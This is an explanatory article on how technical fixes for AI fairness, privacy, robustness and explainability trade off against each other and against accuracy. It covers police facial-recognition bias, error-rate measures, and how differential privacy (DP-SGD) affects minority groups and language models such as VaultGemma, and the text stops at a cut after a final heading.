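# Trade-offs Between Technical Fixes for AI Ethics Problems

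## How a fix for one harm can worsen another

Technical fixes to AI systems can protect people's privacy, reduce bias, prevent dangerous outputs or make decisions easier to explain, but a fix for one of these problems can worsen another or make the system less useful. In September 2024, tests showed that the software British police used to compare a suspect's photograph with 19 million custody photographs suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Police chiefs ordered forces to accept only closer matches. The journalists Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported in December 2025 that the change greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning any possible match from 56% to 14%, and that the chiefs reversed it a month later after forces complained.

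### How developers train a model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer collects examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether each was repaid. A program compares the model's prediction for each example with the known answer and computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many times.

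A model with a single parameter, w, predicts w times its input. If w is 1, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6, the model predicts 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so raising w lowers the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient from w raises it to 1.8, which brings the prediction to 3.6 and the error down to 5.76. Large neural networks learn by the same kind of correction, applied to billions of parameters at once.

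This procedure explains some side effects. The program lowers the average loss, so if 950 of 1,000 examples come from one group, that group's examples produce most of the corrections. All groups share the same parameters, so a correction for one group's examples can change the predictions for everyone else.

Fixes act at different points in the procedure. Reweighting gives some examples more influence than others to reduce bias. Amsterdam used it on a model that screened welfare applications. Adversarial training adds deliberately altered inputs to the training data so that small changes to an input do not mislead the model. Differential privacy guarantees that no single record changes the results by much, and the usual way to give a neural network this guarantee is to add noise to the gradients. Other fixes, like the one the police used, leave training alone and change only what happens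 to the output.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, conjectured that many of the side effects arise because a fix often changes how much a model overfits or memorises, and so changes its exposure to every attack that exploits either one, whatever the fix was for. A model overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones, and it memorises a record when it gets that record right only because the record was in the training data. For example, adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but also makes it easier for an attacker to work out whose records were in the training data. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, built software to measure such side effects, and noted that nobody had yet comprehensively evaluated the other factors involved, such as the size of the model and of the dataset. For now, the conjecture is mainly useful for deciding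 which side effects to look for.

### Values, measures and error rates

Privacy and fairness are values, which Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, define as commitments that people hold deeply and share reasonably widely, rather than mere desires or preferences. A training program cannot work with a commitment, so a developer chooses a number to represent the value. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, describe two common readings of fairness. On one, the fairest model makes the fewest errors for the largest share of individuals, so fairness and overall accuracy go together by definition. On the other, the fairest model has similar error rates across groups, so fairness can conflict with overall accuracy.

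There are several kinds of error rate. Suppose a bank's model flags applicants who are likely to default, and the bank later learns whether 1,000 applicants defaulted. A confusion matrix is a table that counts these applicants by whether the model flagged them and whether they defaulted.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 230 |
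| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of people for whom the prediction is true, is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Accuracy is 870 in 1,000, or 87%. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom the model missed, 50 in 200, or 25%. The 80 people in the top right-hand cell can produce three different figures:

- The false positive rate divides them by everyone who repaid: 80 in 800, or 10%.
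- The false discovery rate divides them by everyone flagged: 80 in 230, or about 35%.
- The false positive share divides them by the whole group: 80 in 1,000, or 8%.

A reliable borrower worried about being wrongly refused cares about the false positive rate, while a loan officer deciding how far to trust a flag needs the false discovery rate.

A statistic's denominator is not always clear from its name. Guidance from the College of Policing on live facial recognition defines a "false alert rate", also known as the false positive identification rate, as false alerts divided by everyone who passes the camera, which makes it a false positive share. In a crowd where almost nobody is on the watchlist, this share nearly equals the false positive rate, but the gap between them grows as the base rate rises. An average across all subjects can also hide large differences between groups. In tests of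 the custody-photograph software, the false positive identification rate was more than a hundred times higher for Black subjects (5.5%) than for white subjects (0.04%), and was 4.0% for Asian subjects, according to Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

### Dominated options and the Pareto frontier

Developers usually have several candidate models. A developer with four might score them on accuracy and on the gap between two groups' false positive rates, where a smaller gap is better.

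| Model | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8 points |
| B | 87% | 3 points |
| C | 85% | 5 points |
| D | 82% | 1 point |

Model B is both more accurate than C and more even between the groups. C is therefore a dominated option, meaning that another option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A, B and D make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which any alternative that is better on one measure is worse on the other. Going from B to D narrows the gap by two points but lowers accuracy by five, and whether that is worthwhile is a question about values. A team that compared only C with D would conclude that greater fairness requires giving up three points of accuracy, and would miss that switching from C to B improves both.

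The frontier depends on which options and measures are compared. A new training method might produce a model with 90% accuracy and a one-point gap, which would dominate all four. Adding a third measure, such as how easily a decision can be explained, can put a dominated option back on the frontier. This would happen to C if it were a short list of rules that a loan officer could explain to an applicant and the others were opaque.

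### Where conflicts come from

It helps to sort conflicts by their origin, because the origin determines what a developer can do about them.

Some requirements cannot mathematically hold together. Suppose the bank's model also scores a second group of 1,000 people, half of whom default, with the same 10% false positive rate and the same 25% false negative rate. It flags 375 of the 500 defaulters and 50 of the 500 who repay. Of the 425 people flagged, 50 are flagged wrongly, a false discovery rate of about 12%, against 35% in the first group. A flag is now much weaker evidence against a member of the first group, even though the model treats the two groups identically by the other measures. Writing p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the share of defaulters flagged:

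false discovery rate = FPR × (1 − p) / [FPR × (1 − p) + TPR × p]

A model that catches some defaulters can have equal FPR, TPR and false discovery rates across groups only if the base rate p is also equal across groups or the model produces no false positives. Otherwise, more data and better engineering will not remove the conflict, and someone has to decide which requirement to relax.

Other conflicts arise when fixes compete for a limited resource. Collecting less personal data protects privacy, but it leaves the model less to learn from. The noise added for differential privacy limits what a model can learn, especially about small groups, because they have few records. These trade-offs hold for a fixed amount of data, but a developer may be able to find more records or use the existing ones better. The effect of federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without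 pooling their records, depends on which resource is scarce. Sanderson and colleagues note that it can lower accuracy when the institutions' data differ a lot, and raise it when training time is short, because many computers can process more data than one.

A third group of conflicts comes from methods that do more damage than necessary. For example, stripping a medical model of every signal connected with sex removes prejudice but also information about real differences in disease risk. A better method would remedy such conflicts. The police threshold seems to be one of these cases. The software scores how alike two faces are and returns the pairs that score above a threshold, so raising the threshold removes both wrong and correct suggestions. The fall from 56% to 14% counts both, so it does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In its *Summary* (2025) of the tests, the UK government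 reported that it had bought another algorithm, which police could use at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. If that holds up in daily use, the 2024 dilemma was due to one algorithm rather than to face matching in general. Progress in practice has been slower. In November 2026 police inspectors still reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a second-hand account of a Guardian story.

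These conflicts can have different causes, sometimes more than one at once, but they all look alike because one metric improves while another gets worse. A team that mistakes the limits of a crude method for a mathematical limit accepts a loss it could have avoided. A team that makes the opposite mistake spends its budget looking for a model that cannot exist.

In their report on algorithms and data, Whittlestone and colleagues sort conflicts by whether they can be resolved. A true dilemma cannot be. A dilemma in practice, such as the conflict between accuracy and transparency, exists because of current limits on technology, time or money. A false dilemma is one where people have overlooked another option, as when a company announces that privacy must be sacrificed without studying other ways to reach its goal. When facing a dilemma in practice, people can either use the technology now and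 accept some trade-off, or hold it back and fund research, so they must also weigh present benefits against future ones. People can use these categories to decide whether to keep looking for a solution, and the origin of a conflict suggests what the solution would involve.

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Position*, that trade-offs arise from incompatible requirements for stability. Fairness requires that a model's behaviour stay the same when a protected attribute such as sex changes. Privacy requires that it stay the same when one person's record enters or leaves the data, and robustness that it hold up when conditions change. But a model can become more accurate on the existing data by using any correlation that happens to predict the answer. They propose modelling cause and effect so that a developer can block only the unfair or unstable routes from input to prediction.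 This explains well why some methods are blunt, since those methods block other routes too. In a simulation with invented data, they improved fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability together without losing accuracy. Real projects are harder because, as they acknowledge, observational data alone generally cannot show which correlations are causal. A diagram of causes also would not supply the missing records of a small group.

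### From principles to a catalogue of interactions

Interest in these conflicts grew out of dissatisfaction with lists of ethical principles, which companies, professional bodies and governments published in large numbers from 2017 onwards. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) reported at least 84 such initiatives and warned that their apparent consensus hid deep political and moral disagreement.

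In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) urged the field to study tensions, cases where it appears necessary to give up one value or goal to realise another. One of their examples concerned a House of Lords committee, which had declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. They pointed out that some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but may not be fully explainable, and that everyone concerned might still want to use them. A principle that forbids such use hides the choice between accuracy and explainability. They also expected that naming a tension would prompt research to remove it, as had already happened with accuracy and interpretability.

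Sanderson and colleagues turned the idea into a catalogue in 2023. They gathered published findings on accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency, and described ten interactions. Four are mainly conflicts:

- Fairness constraints generally lower overall accuracy.
- Differential privacy lowers accuracy too, usually by a little but by more for under-represented groups.
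- For that reason differential privacy also tends to reduce fairness.
- Publishing the details of a system can help attackers to identify people in the data or to fool the model, although security specialists have long disputed how much protection secrecy gives.

In another four cases, the effect depends on circumstances. Training a model to cope with wrong labels tends to raise accuracy. Training it to resist deliberate attacks tends to raise accuracy when the dataset is small, because it reduces overfitting, but tends to lower accuracy when the dataset is large. Resistance to attacks can also widen differences in accuracy between groups, though a text classifier can be fairer if its output stays the same when someone changes the gender of the words. Explainability reduces accuracy if the developer switches to a simpler model. Using a second, simplified model to explain the original can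 avoid this loss, but the explanations may misdescribe what the original is doing. Openness about a system exposes unfairness and brings pressure to correct it, but it can also help people game the system.

Privacy and robustness help each other. Both guard against misuse, and researchers have built single methods that provide both. Similarly, a developer who documents a system well enough to explain it has also done much of the work needed for disclosure. A team that expects only trade-offs could easily duplicate work by building protections separately when it might have built them together.

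The catalogue mostly gives the direction of each effect and seldom its size. It also does not specify which value should take priority, and that gap has persisted. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, found no generally agreed framework for handling the trade-offs and thought many developers were unaware of them. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper for software engineers, still describes practitioners facing conflicting principles with no way to tell which takes precedence.

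Researchers disagree even about whether some goals conflict. Binkyte and colleagues call fairness and privacy "often mutually reinforcing" and say they conflict when the loss of performance falls disproportionately on sensitive groups. Sanderson and colleagues list the two as conflicting, but their evidence is only about differential privacy, and they cite work on specially built models that stay approximately fair under it.

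## How differential privacy lowers accuracy, and for which groups

Differential privacy lowers a model's accuracy because it limits how much the model can learn from each record. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which groups lose the most accuracy, why, and whether better settings can even out the losses.

### The guarantee

A training program M takes a dataset and returns a model. The program uses random noise, so the same data can lead to many different models, some more probable than others. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible models,

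Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small constant δ. Someone who studies the finished model therefore learns little about whether a particular person was in the data.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.1, so adding someone's record can raise the probability of a result from 10% to at most about 11%. The factor is 2.7 when ε is 1, 148 when it is 5 and about 22,000 when it is 10. These are worst-case limits, and the true change may be much smaller. Researchers who train neural networks often aim for an ε below 10, because small budgets can make the model too inaccurate to be useful.

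The allowance δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. Developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records, because a program that published one randomly chosen record in full would have a δ of exactly that size and would clearly not be private.

Privacy losses add up across computations on the same data, so two computations that each have an ε of 5 have a combined ε of at most 10. Nothing people later do with a private model can weaken its guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the data.

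### DP-SGD step by step

The standard way to give a neural network this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Google also used to train its language model VaultGemma. It changes the ordinary training procedure at two points, clipping and noise:

1. The program draws a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares.
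2. It clips each gradient. If the length exceeds a limit C, the program shrinks the gradient to length C and keeps its direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every number in the sum, with a standard deviation of σ × C. The developer chooses σ, and a larger σ gives stronger privacy.
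5. It divides by the size of the batch and updates the parameters as in ordinary training.

Each training round uses some of the privacy budget, and training has to stop when the budget runs out. Clipping ensures that one record can shift the sum by at most C, so noise in proportion to C can hide whether the record was there. Without clipping, one extreme record could shift the sum by more than any fixed amount of noise could hide.

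Suppose a batch holds 90 examples from a majority and 10 from a minority. The model is already fairly accurate on the majority, so each majority gradient has length 1, but it makes large errors on the minority, whose gradients have length 5. If the gradients within each group all point the same way, the majority's add up to a length of 90 and the minority's to 50, which is 36% of the total of 140. Clipping with C = 1 limits each gradient to length 1, which leaves the majority's unchanged and reduces the minority's sum to 10, or 10% of the new total of 100. Clipping therefore removes the minority's extra influence on the parameters, which would have helped to correct the model's errors on that group.

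The same noise therefore distorts the minority's weaker signal more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 units along any given direction, a random push of that size changes the majority's pull of 90 units by about 6% and the minority's pull of 10 units by half. Such pushes partly cancel out over many training rounds, but the privacy budget limits the number of rounds.

Raising C does not solve the problem, because the noise must grow with it. With C = 5, the program clips nothing and the minority regains its 36% share, but the noise rises to 25 units. The minority's pull is still only twice the noise, while the majority's falls from 18 times the noise to 3.6 times.

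### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show the effect, on several tasks:

- **Faces.** They trained a model to classify gender on 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In a second test, on age, the subgroups with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training lost the most.
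- **Tweets.** They trained a model to tell positive from negative posts, using 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private models learned the first almost perfectly and did much worse on the second. To make the task learnable at all, the researchers had added a telltale emoji to 90% of the tweets, so the result is weak evidence about real language.
- **Species.** On photographs of plants and animals, the private model nearly matched the ordinary one for common classes and fell well behind for rare ones. Reptiles were an exception: they were fairly rare, yet both models recognised them well.
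- **Next words.** A private model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts favoured very common words. It did worse than the ordinary model for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, but better for those with tiny ones.

To find the cause, they used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and cut the number of 8s to 500, leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. A model trained in the ordinary way recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A model trained using DP-SGD with an ε of 6.23 recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

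They then tested clipping and noise separately, and either one alone gave 93% accuracy on the 8s. They conjectured that unclipped gradients from the 8s are large enough to overcome the noise, and that clipped gradients without noise can still adjust parts of the model that the other digits do not affect. When both apply, the noise overwhelms the small clipped gradients. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so there were few gradients from 8s to average. Longer training did not close the gap, and larger batches narrowed it only by using more of the privacy budget.

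### Group size, gradient size or direction

These results suggested that small groups lose the most accuracy. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the MNIST test and added the task of predicting income from two sets of census records, the American Adult data and a Dutch set.

| Data | Group | Examples | Ordinary accuracy | Private accuracy | Loss in points |
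|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digit 8 | 500 | 92.9% | 24.9% | 68.1 |
| MNIST | Digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0% | 92.0% | 7.1 |
| Adult | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 7.4 |
| Adult | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | 2.8 |
| Dutch | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | 15.3 |
| Dutch | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 4.7 |

Men lost more accuracy than women on the Adult data, although they made up two-thirds of the sample. They also lost more on the Dutch data, where the groups were equal in size and men had started with higher accuracy. So neither small group size nor low initial accuracy explains every case. In all three datasets, the group that lost more accuracy had larger gradients under private training.

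Xu and colleagues worked out an upper bound on the average error that privacy adds to the gradient of a group k with b examples in the batch, using a slightly different kind of noise to simplify the derivation:

error ≤ (1/b) × C/ε + (1/b) × Σ max(0, |g| − C)

The first term is the noise divided by the number of examples in the group. The second is the average length that clipping removes from the group's gradients. In the earlier example, the minority's noise term is nine times the majority's because the minority has a ninth as many examples. Its clipping term is 4, and the majority's is zero. The noise term harms small groups, and the clipping term harms groups of any size whose gradients are large.

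Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, asked why some groups are more sensitive. They split each group's extra loss into a part due to clipping and a part due to noise. The clipping part depends mainly on the size of the gradients, which tends to be larger for people whose recorded values are extreme. In one round, with step size η, the noise part for group a is about

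½ × η² × C² × σ² × Tr(Hₐ)

where Tr(Hₐ) measures how sharply the group's loss curves when the parameters shift. The curvature is greatest for people near the decision boundary, about whom the model is undecided. For a simple classifier it grows with one minus the sum of the squared predicted probabilities. That quantity is 0.5 for a borrower with a predicted 50% chance of default, and about 0.02 for one with a 99% chance. A slight disturbance of the parameters can flip the decision about the first borrower but hardly ever about the second. A group with many borderline members therefore loses more from the same noise. The proofs about clipping assume that the loss has a smooth bowl shape, which is not true of neural networks, though experiments with neural networks pointed the same way.

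*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) argues that the size of the gradients matters less than how clipping changes their combined direction. If the majority's gradient in the earlier example points due east and the minority's points due north, their sum points 29 degrees north of east before clipping and only 6 degrees after it. A step that is too short still leads towards a better model, and a larger step size can make up for it, but an error in direction accumulates over many rounds, always disadvantaging the same group.

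One experiment used MNIST with few 8s and no added noise to separate clipping's effect on the length of the combined gradient from its effect on the direction. When only the effect on length was kept, the model recognised 93.5% of the 8s and 99.0% of the 2s. When only the effect on direction was kept, it recognised 84.1% of the 8s and 96.8% of the 2s.

These explanations are more compatible than the debate suggests. A model often learns a small group late, so that group's gradients stay large. Clipping then shortens them, which turns the summed gradient towards the other groups. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) combines these causes in one theory that does not assume a bowl-shaped loss. In its upper bound on a group's error, the part due to privacy is inversely proportional to the product of three things: the group's share of the data, the fraction of its gradients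 that survives clipping, and its feature-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the pattern that identifies the group's examples divided by the privacy noise. Halving any one of the three doubles that part of the bound.

The last factor means atypical people can get less accurate results even within a large group. On MNIST, the digits the private model misread were more often badly written. To weaken the pattern, Xu and Chen shrank the object in each picture and padded the rest. With the most padding, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The theory covers only small two-layer networks, and its main result is an upper limit on the loss, so it does not predict how much a given group will lose.

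It also predicts that the noise added for privacy makes a network easier to fool with small deliberate changes to its input. Sanderson and colleagues listed privacy and robustness as values that support each other, but that may not be true of DP-SGD.

### Repairs to the algorithm

Giving a small group's examples more weight, the obvious fix, is hard to combine with DP-SGD because doubling an example's weight also doubles the influence that the noise has to mask. Xu and colleagues instead gave each group its own clipping limit, higher for groups whose gradients more often exceed a base limit. Their method, DPSGD-F, requires data on group membership and gives groups with higher limits weaker privacy protection. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that groups with larger gradients already tend to leak more about their members, so a higher limit could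 improve such a group's accuracy while exposing its members further.

Esipova and colleagues proposed DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which needs no group labels. The method sets a threshold Z that few gradients exceed and multiplies every gradient below it by the same factor, C/Z, which preserves the balance between groups. It clips the few gradients above Z to length C. After each round, it uses a noisy count of the gradients near or above the threshold to adjust Z, with a negligible loss of privacy.

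| | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DPSGD-F | DPSGD-Global-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 8 | 84.3% | 26.3% | 59.3% | 65.5% |
| MNIST, digit 2 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| Faces with glasses | 89.7% | 74.0% | 79.7% | 84.5% |
| Faces without glasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 94.2% |

In these tests by Esipova and colleagues, the new method beat ordinary DP-SGD for every group, so DP-SGD with those settings was a dominated option. The gain comes from using what is in effect a higher clipping limit that adjusts automatically. Shrinking every gradient by C/Z and adding noise in proportion to C gives the same update as clipping at Z, adding noise in proportion to Z, and taking a smaller step. A developer who had already searched for a good clipping limit might therefore gain less from the method.

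Tran and colleagues cite a proof by Cummings and colleagues that exactly equal error rates across groups are impossible under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, unless the model is trivial, such as one that gives everyone the same answer. This is because any model that could result from one dataset could also result from every other, including datasets on which its error rates are unequal. A repair can still make error rates approximately equal.

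### The dispute over tuning

MNIST results vary widely between studies, even with the same shortage of 8s and similar privacy budgets. DP-SGD recognised 77% of the 8s in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's study, 25% in Xu and colleagues' and 26% in Esipova and colleagues'. Much of the accuracy loss evidently depends on the network and its training settings, such as the step size, batch size and clipping limit.

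In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (2023), Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues argued that earlier studies had made private training look worse than it is by using settings suited to ordinary training. They compared three models on each of five datasets: an ordinary model, a private model with the same settings, and a private model with settings tuned for private training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person who has the predicted outcome above a random person who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The gap is the difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served combinations of sex and race.

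| Dataset | AUC: ordinary | AUC: private, old settings | AUC: private, tuned | Gap: ordinary | Gap: private, old settings | Gap: private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| ACS (income) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| ACS (employment) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| LSAC (bar exam) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
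| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Tuning recovered most of the lost performance, and on three datasets the tuned private model had a smaller gap than the ordinary one. The researchers suggested that clipping and noise may reduce overfitting, but did not test this.

The tuned models were less private than they appeared. Training the final model used an ε of 5, but the researchers had already trained other private models on overlapping parts of the same data while searching for settings. They conservatively estimated the total ε, including the search, at 27. As a worst-case guarantee, an ε of 27 allows one record to change the probability of a given output by a factor of more than 500 billion.

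Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested DP-SGD on six datasets, two of them image datasets, mostly with an ε of 5. They trained up to 384 private models per dataset. With the settings used for non-private training, DP-SGD lowered overall accuracy on all six datasets and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Tuning the settings raised overall accuracy on all six, but it narrowed only two of the four widened gaps, reducing the one on Adult and removing the one on COMPAS. It did not significantly reduce the accuracy gap on the image datasets.

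They also reanalysed the results of Santana de Oliveira and colleagues. Private training with the old settings had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, ACS Income and Adult. Tuning removed the widening on ACS Income but not on Adult.

Whether a disparity appears depends on the measure. In tests by Demelius and colleagues, private training with borrowed settings widened the accuracy gap but not the AUC gap on Adult, and did the reverse on ACS employment. Some of these results may be due to chance, because the team compared only five runs of each model and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The drop in overall accuracy, which occurred on every dataset, is better supported.

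Tuning is still worthwhile because, on several datasets, the more accurate private models also had smaller gaps between groups. Private models with similarly high accuracy had similar gaps, so tuning for accuracy alone achieved most of the possible gain in fairness. DPSGD-Global-Adapt performed worse in this wider test than in the original one. After tuning, it significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on both image datasets but on none of the four tabular ones, though it rarely made results worse.

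Tuning leaks information because the choice of settings depends on the data. If a developer tries 100 settings and publishes the best model, one unusual record may determine which settings are chosen. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed that reusing settings chosen in non-private runs can also leak private information. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the leak is modest if every trial run is itself private. Adding up the privacy budgets of 100 runs, each with an ε of 5, would give 500, but their method gives a far smaller total.

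*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) reports that developers often ignore the privacy loss from tuning, and derives a tighter limit for DP-SGD. Demelius and colleagues cite evidence that tuning leaks hardly anything in practical settings, where an attacker cannot interfere with how the developer tests the models. The figure of 27 therefore probably far overstates what real attacks could reveal, but it is the guarantee the developers could honestly state for their procedure.

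### Equality through worse models

Strengthening privacy can first widen the accuracy gap between groups and then narrow it. Suppose an ordinary model is right for 95% of one group and 85% of another on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common. Moderate noise might reduce these figures to 92% and 74%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 18. With much more noise, the model learns nothing and is right half the time for everyone, which closes the gap. When ε and δ are both zero, the training program has to behave identically whatever the data, so it cannot learn about either group. Demelius and colleagues report that Farrand and colleagues found in 2020 that tight privacy could make a model fairer by making it more random, but also less accurate overall.

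Bad settings can have the same effect at a looser privacy budget. On COMPAS, a set of records of convicted people, the private model with old settings in the table above had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, yet the largest gap between groups in the share of people flagged fell from 51 percentage points to 33.

Demelius and colleagues trained a model privately on COMPAS with borrowed settings, and it predicted no re-arrests. Its false positive rate was 0% and its false negative rate was 100% for both men and women, so it was perfectly fair by those measures. But 29% of the women in the data and 50% of the men were re-arrested, so the model was right about 71% of the women and 50% of the men, an accuracy gap of 21 points. A developer who looked only at error rates would miss this gap, and would also miss that the model is useless if the report gave only the differences between the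 groups.

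## What private training does to language models

Differential privacy weakens what a classifier learns about small groups. In a language model, it weakens knowledge of rare facts, because a fact that appears in few documents gives the model little to learn from. The text people most want to protect, such as a patient's diagnosis or a home address, also tends to appear in few documents, so private training removes useful knowledge along with secrets.

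### Why rare facts and private text are hard to separate

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. To test whether the documents were the cause, the researchers retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some of the questions, and its accuracy dropped sharply on those that had originally had many.

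*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed mathematically that a model may need to memorise even examples that look useless. Many datasets contain a long tail of unusual examples, each the only one of its kind. Some of these kinds will come up again and others never will, but a single example of each isn't enough to predict which. To do well on the kinds that recur, a model has to memorise the ones that don't as well. In Feldman's calculation for 50,000 training examples whose kinds follow a typical long-tailed pattern, about 17% of the examples would be the only one of their kind. A model that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

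Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation. With an ε of 2, and ignoring the tiny δ, if a model trained without a record would give the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, a model trained with it can do so at most about 7 times in 1,000. The same limit applies whether the record contains a stranger's phone number or an obscure poet's birthplace.

### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

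In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that was then the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma*, the technical report by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), gives a guarantee of ε at most 2 and δ about one in nine billion for sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

The guarantee applies to each sequence, which is not the same as a person or a document. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and combined short ones. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. The protection weakens when the same information appears in more sequences, because k sequences together have a budget of k times ε. In the example above, the ceiling of 7 correct answers in 1,000 rises to about 400 if three sequences contain the answer.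 If four do, the guarantee no longer limits the number of correct answers.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain informally that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. Someone whose address appears on dozens of web pages therefore gets little formal protection. Sinha and McKenna recommend a guarantee for each user when developers can tell which data belong to whom.

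Google also tested for memorisation directly. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of the training text and checked whether the model produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% changed. VaultGemma never did, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy reproduced some text. The test detects only verbatim or near-verbatim copying, but the formal guarantee also limits subtler leaks from a single sequence.

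### Why private language models are small

Because DP-SGD adds noise for every parameter but clips each example's whole gradient to a fixed length, the total noise grows with the size of the model while the useful signal does not. Larger batches compensate, because the program divides the noise by the batch size. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences. If the clipping limit is 1, the noise in each averaged gradient had a total length of about

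0.614 × √1,000,000,000 / 518,000 ≈ 0.04

where 0.614 is the noise setting σ. With the same σ and batches of 1,024, the length would be about 19, far more than the averaged gradient's maximum of 1.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels to find the best use of limited resources. They found that the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one for the same amount of computing. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it.

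Extra computing also stops helping eventually unless the developer has more data or accepts weaker privacy. With one sequence from each of 100 million people and an ε of 1, the gains level off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a billion-parameter model optimally by collecting data from a billion people and using an ε of about 10. VaultGemma could meet a stricter privacy budget partly because it protects individual sequences rather than people, and its 13 trillion tokens of training text make nearly 13 billion sequences.

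These predictions come from small models of an older type, but an updated version predicted VaultGemma's final training loss to within 1%. Developers can therefore plan around the trade-off between privacy, data and computing, though they cannot tell from a prediction of average loss which facts the model will miss.

### The cost in knowledge

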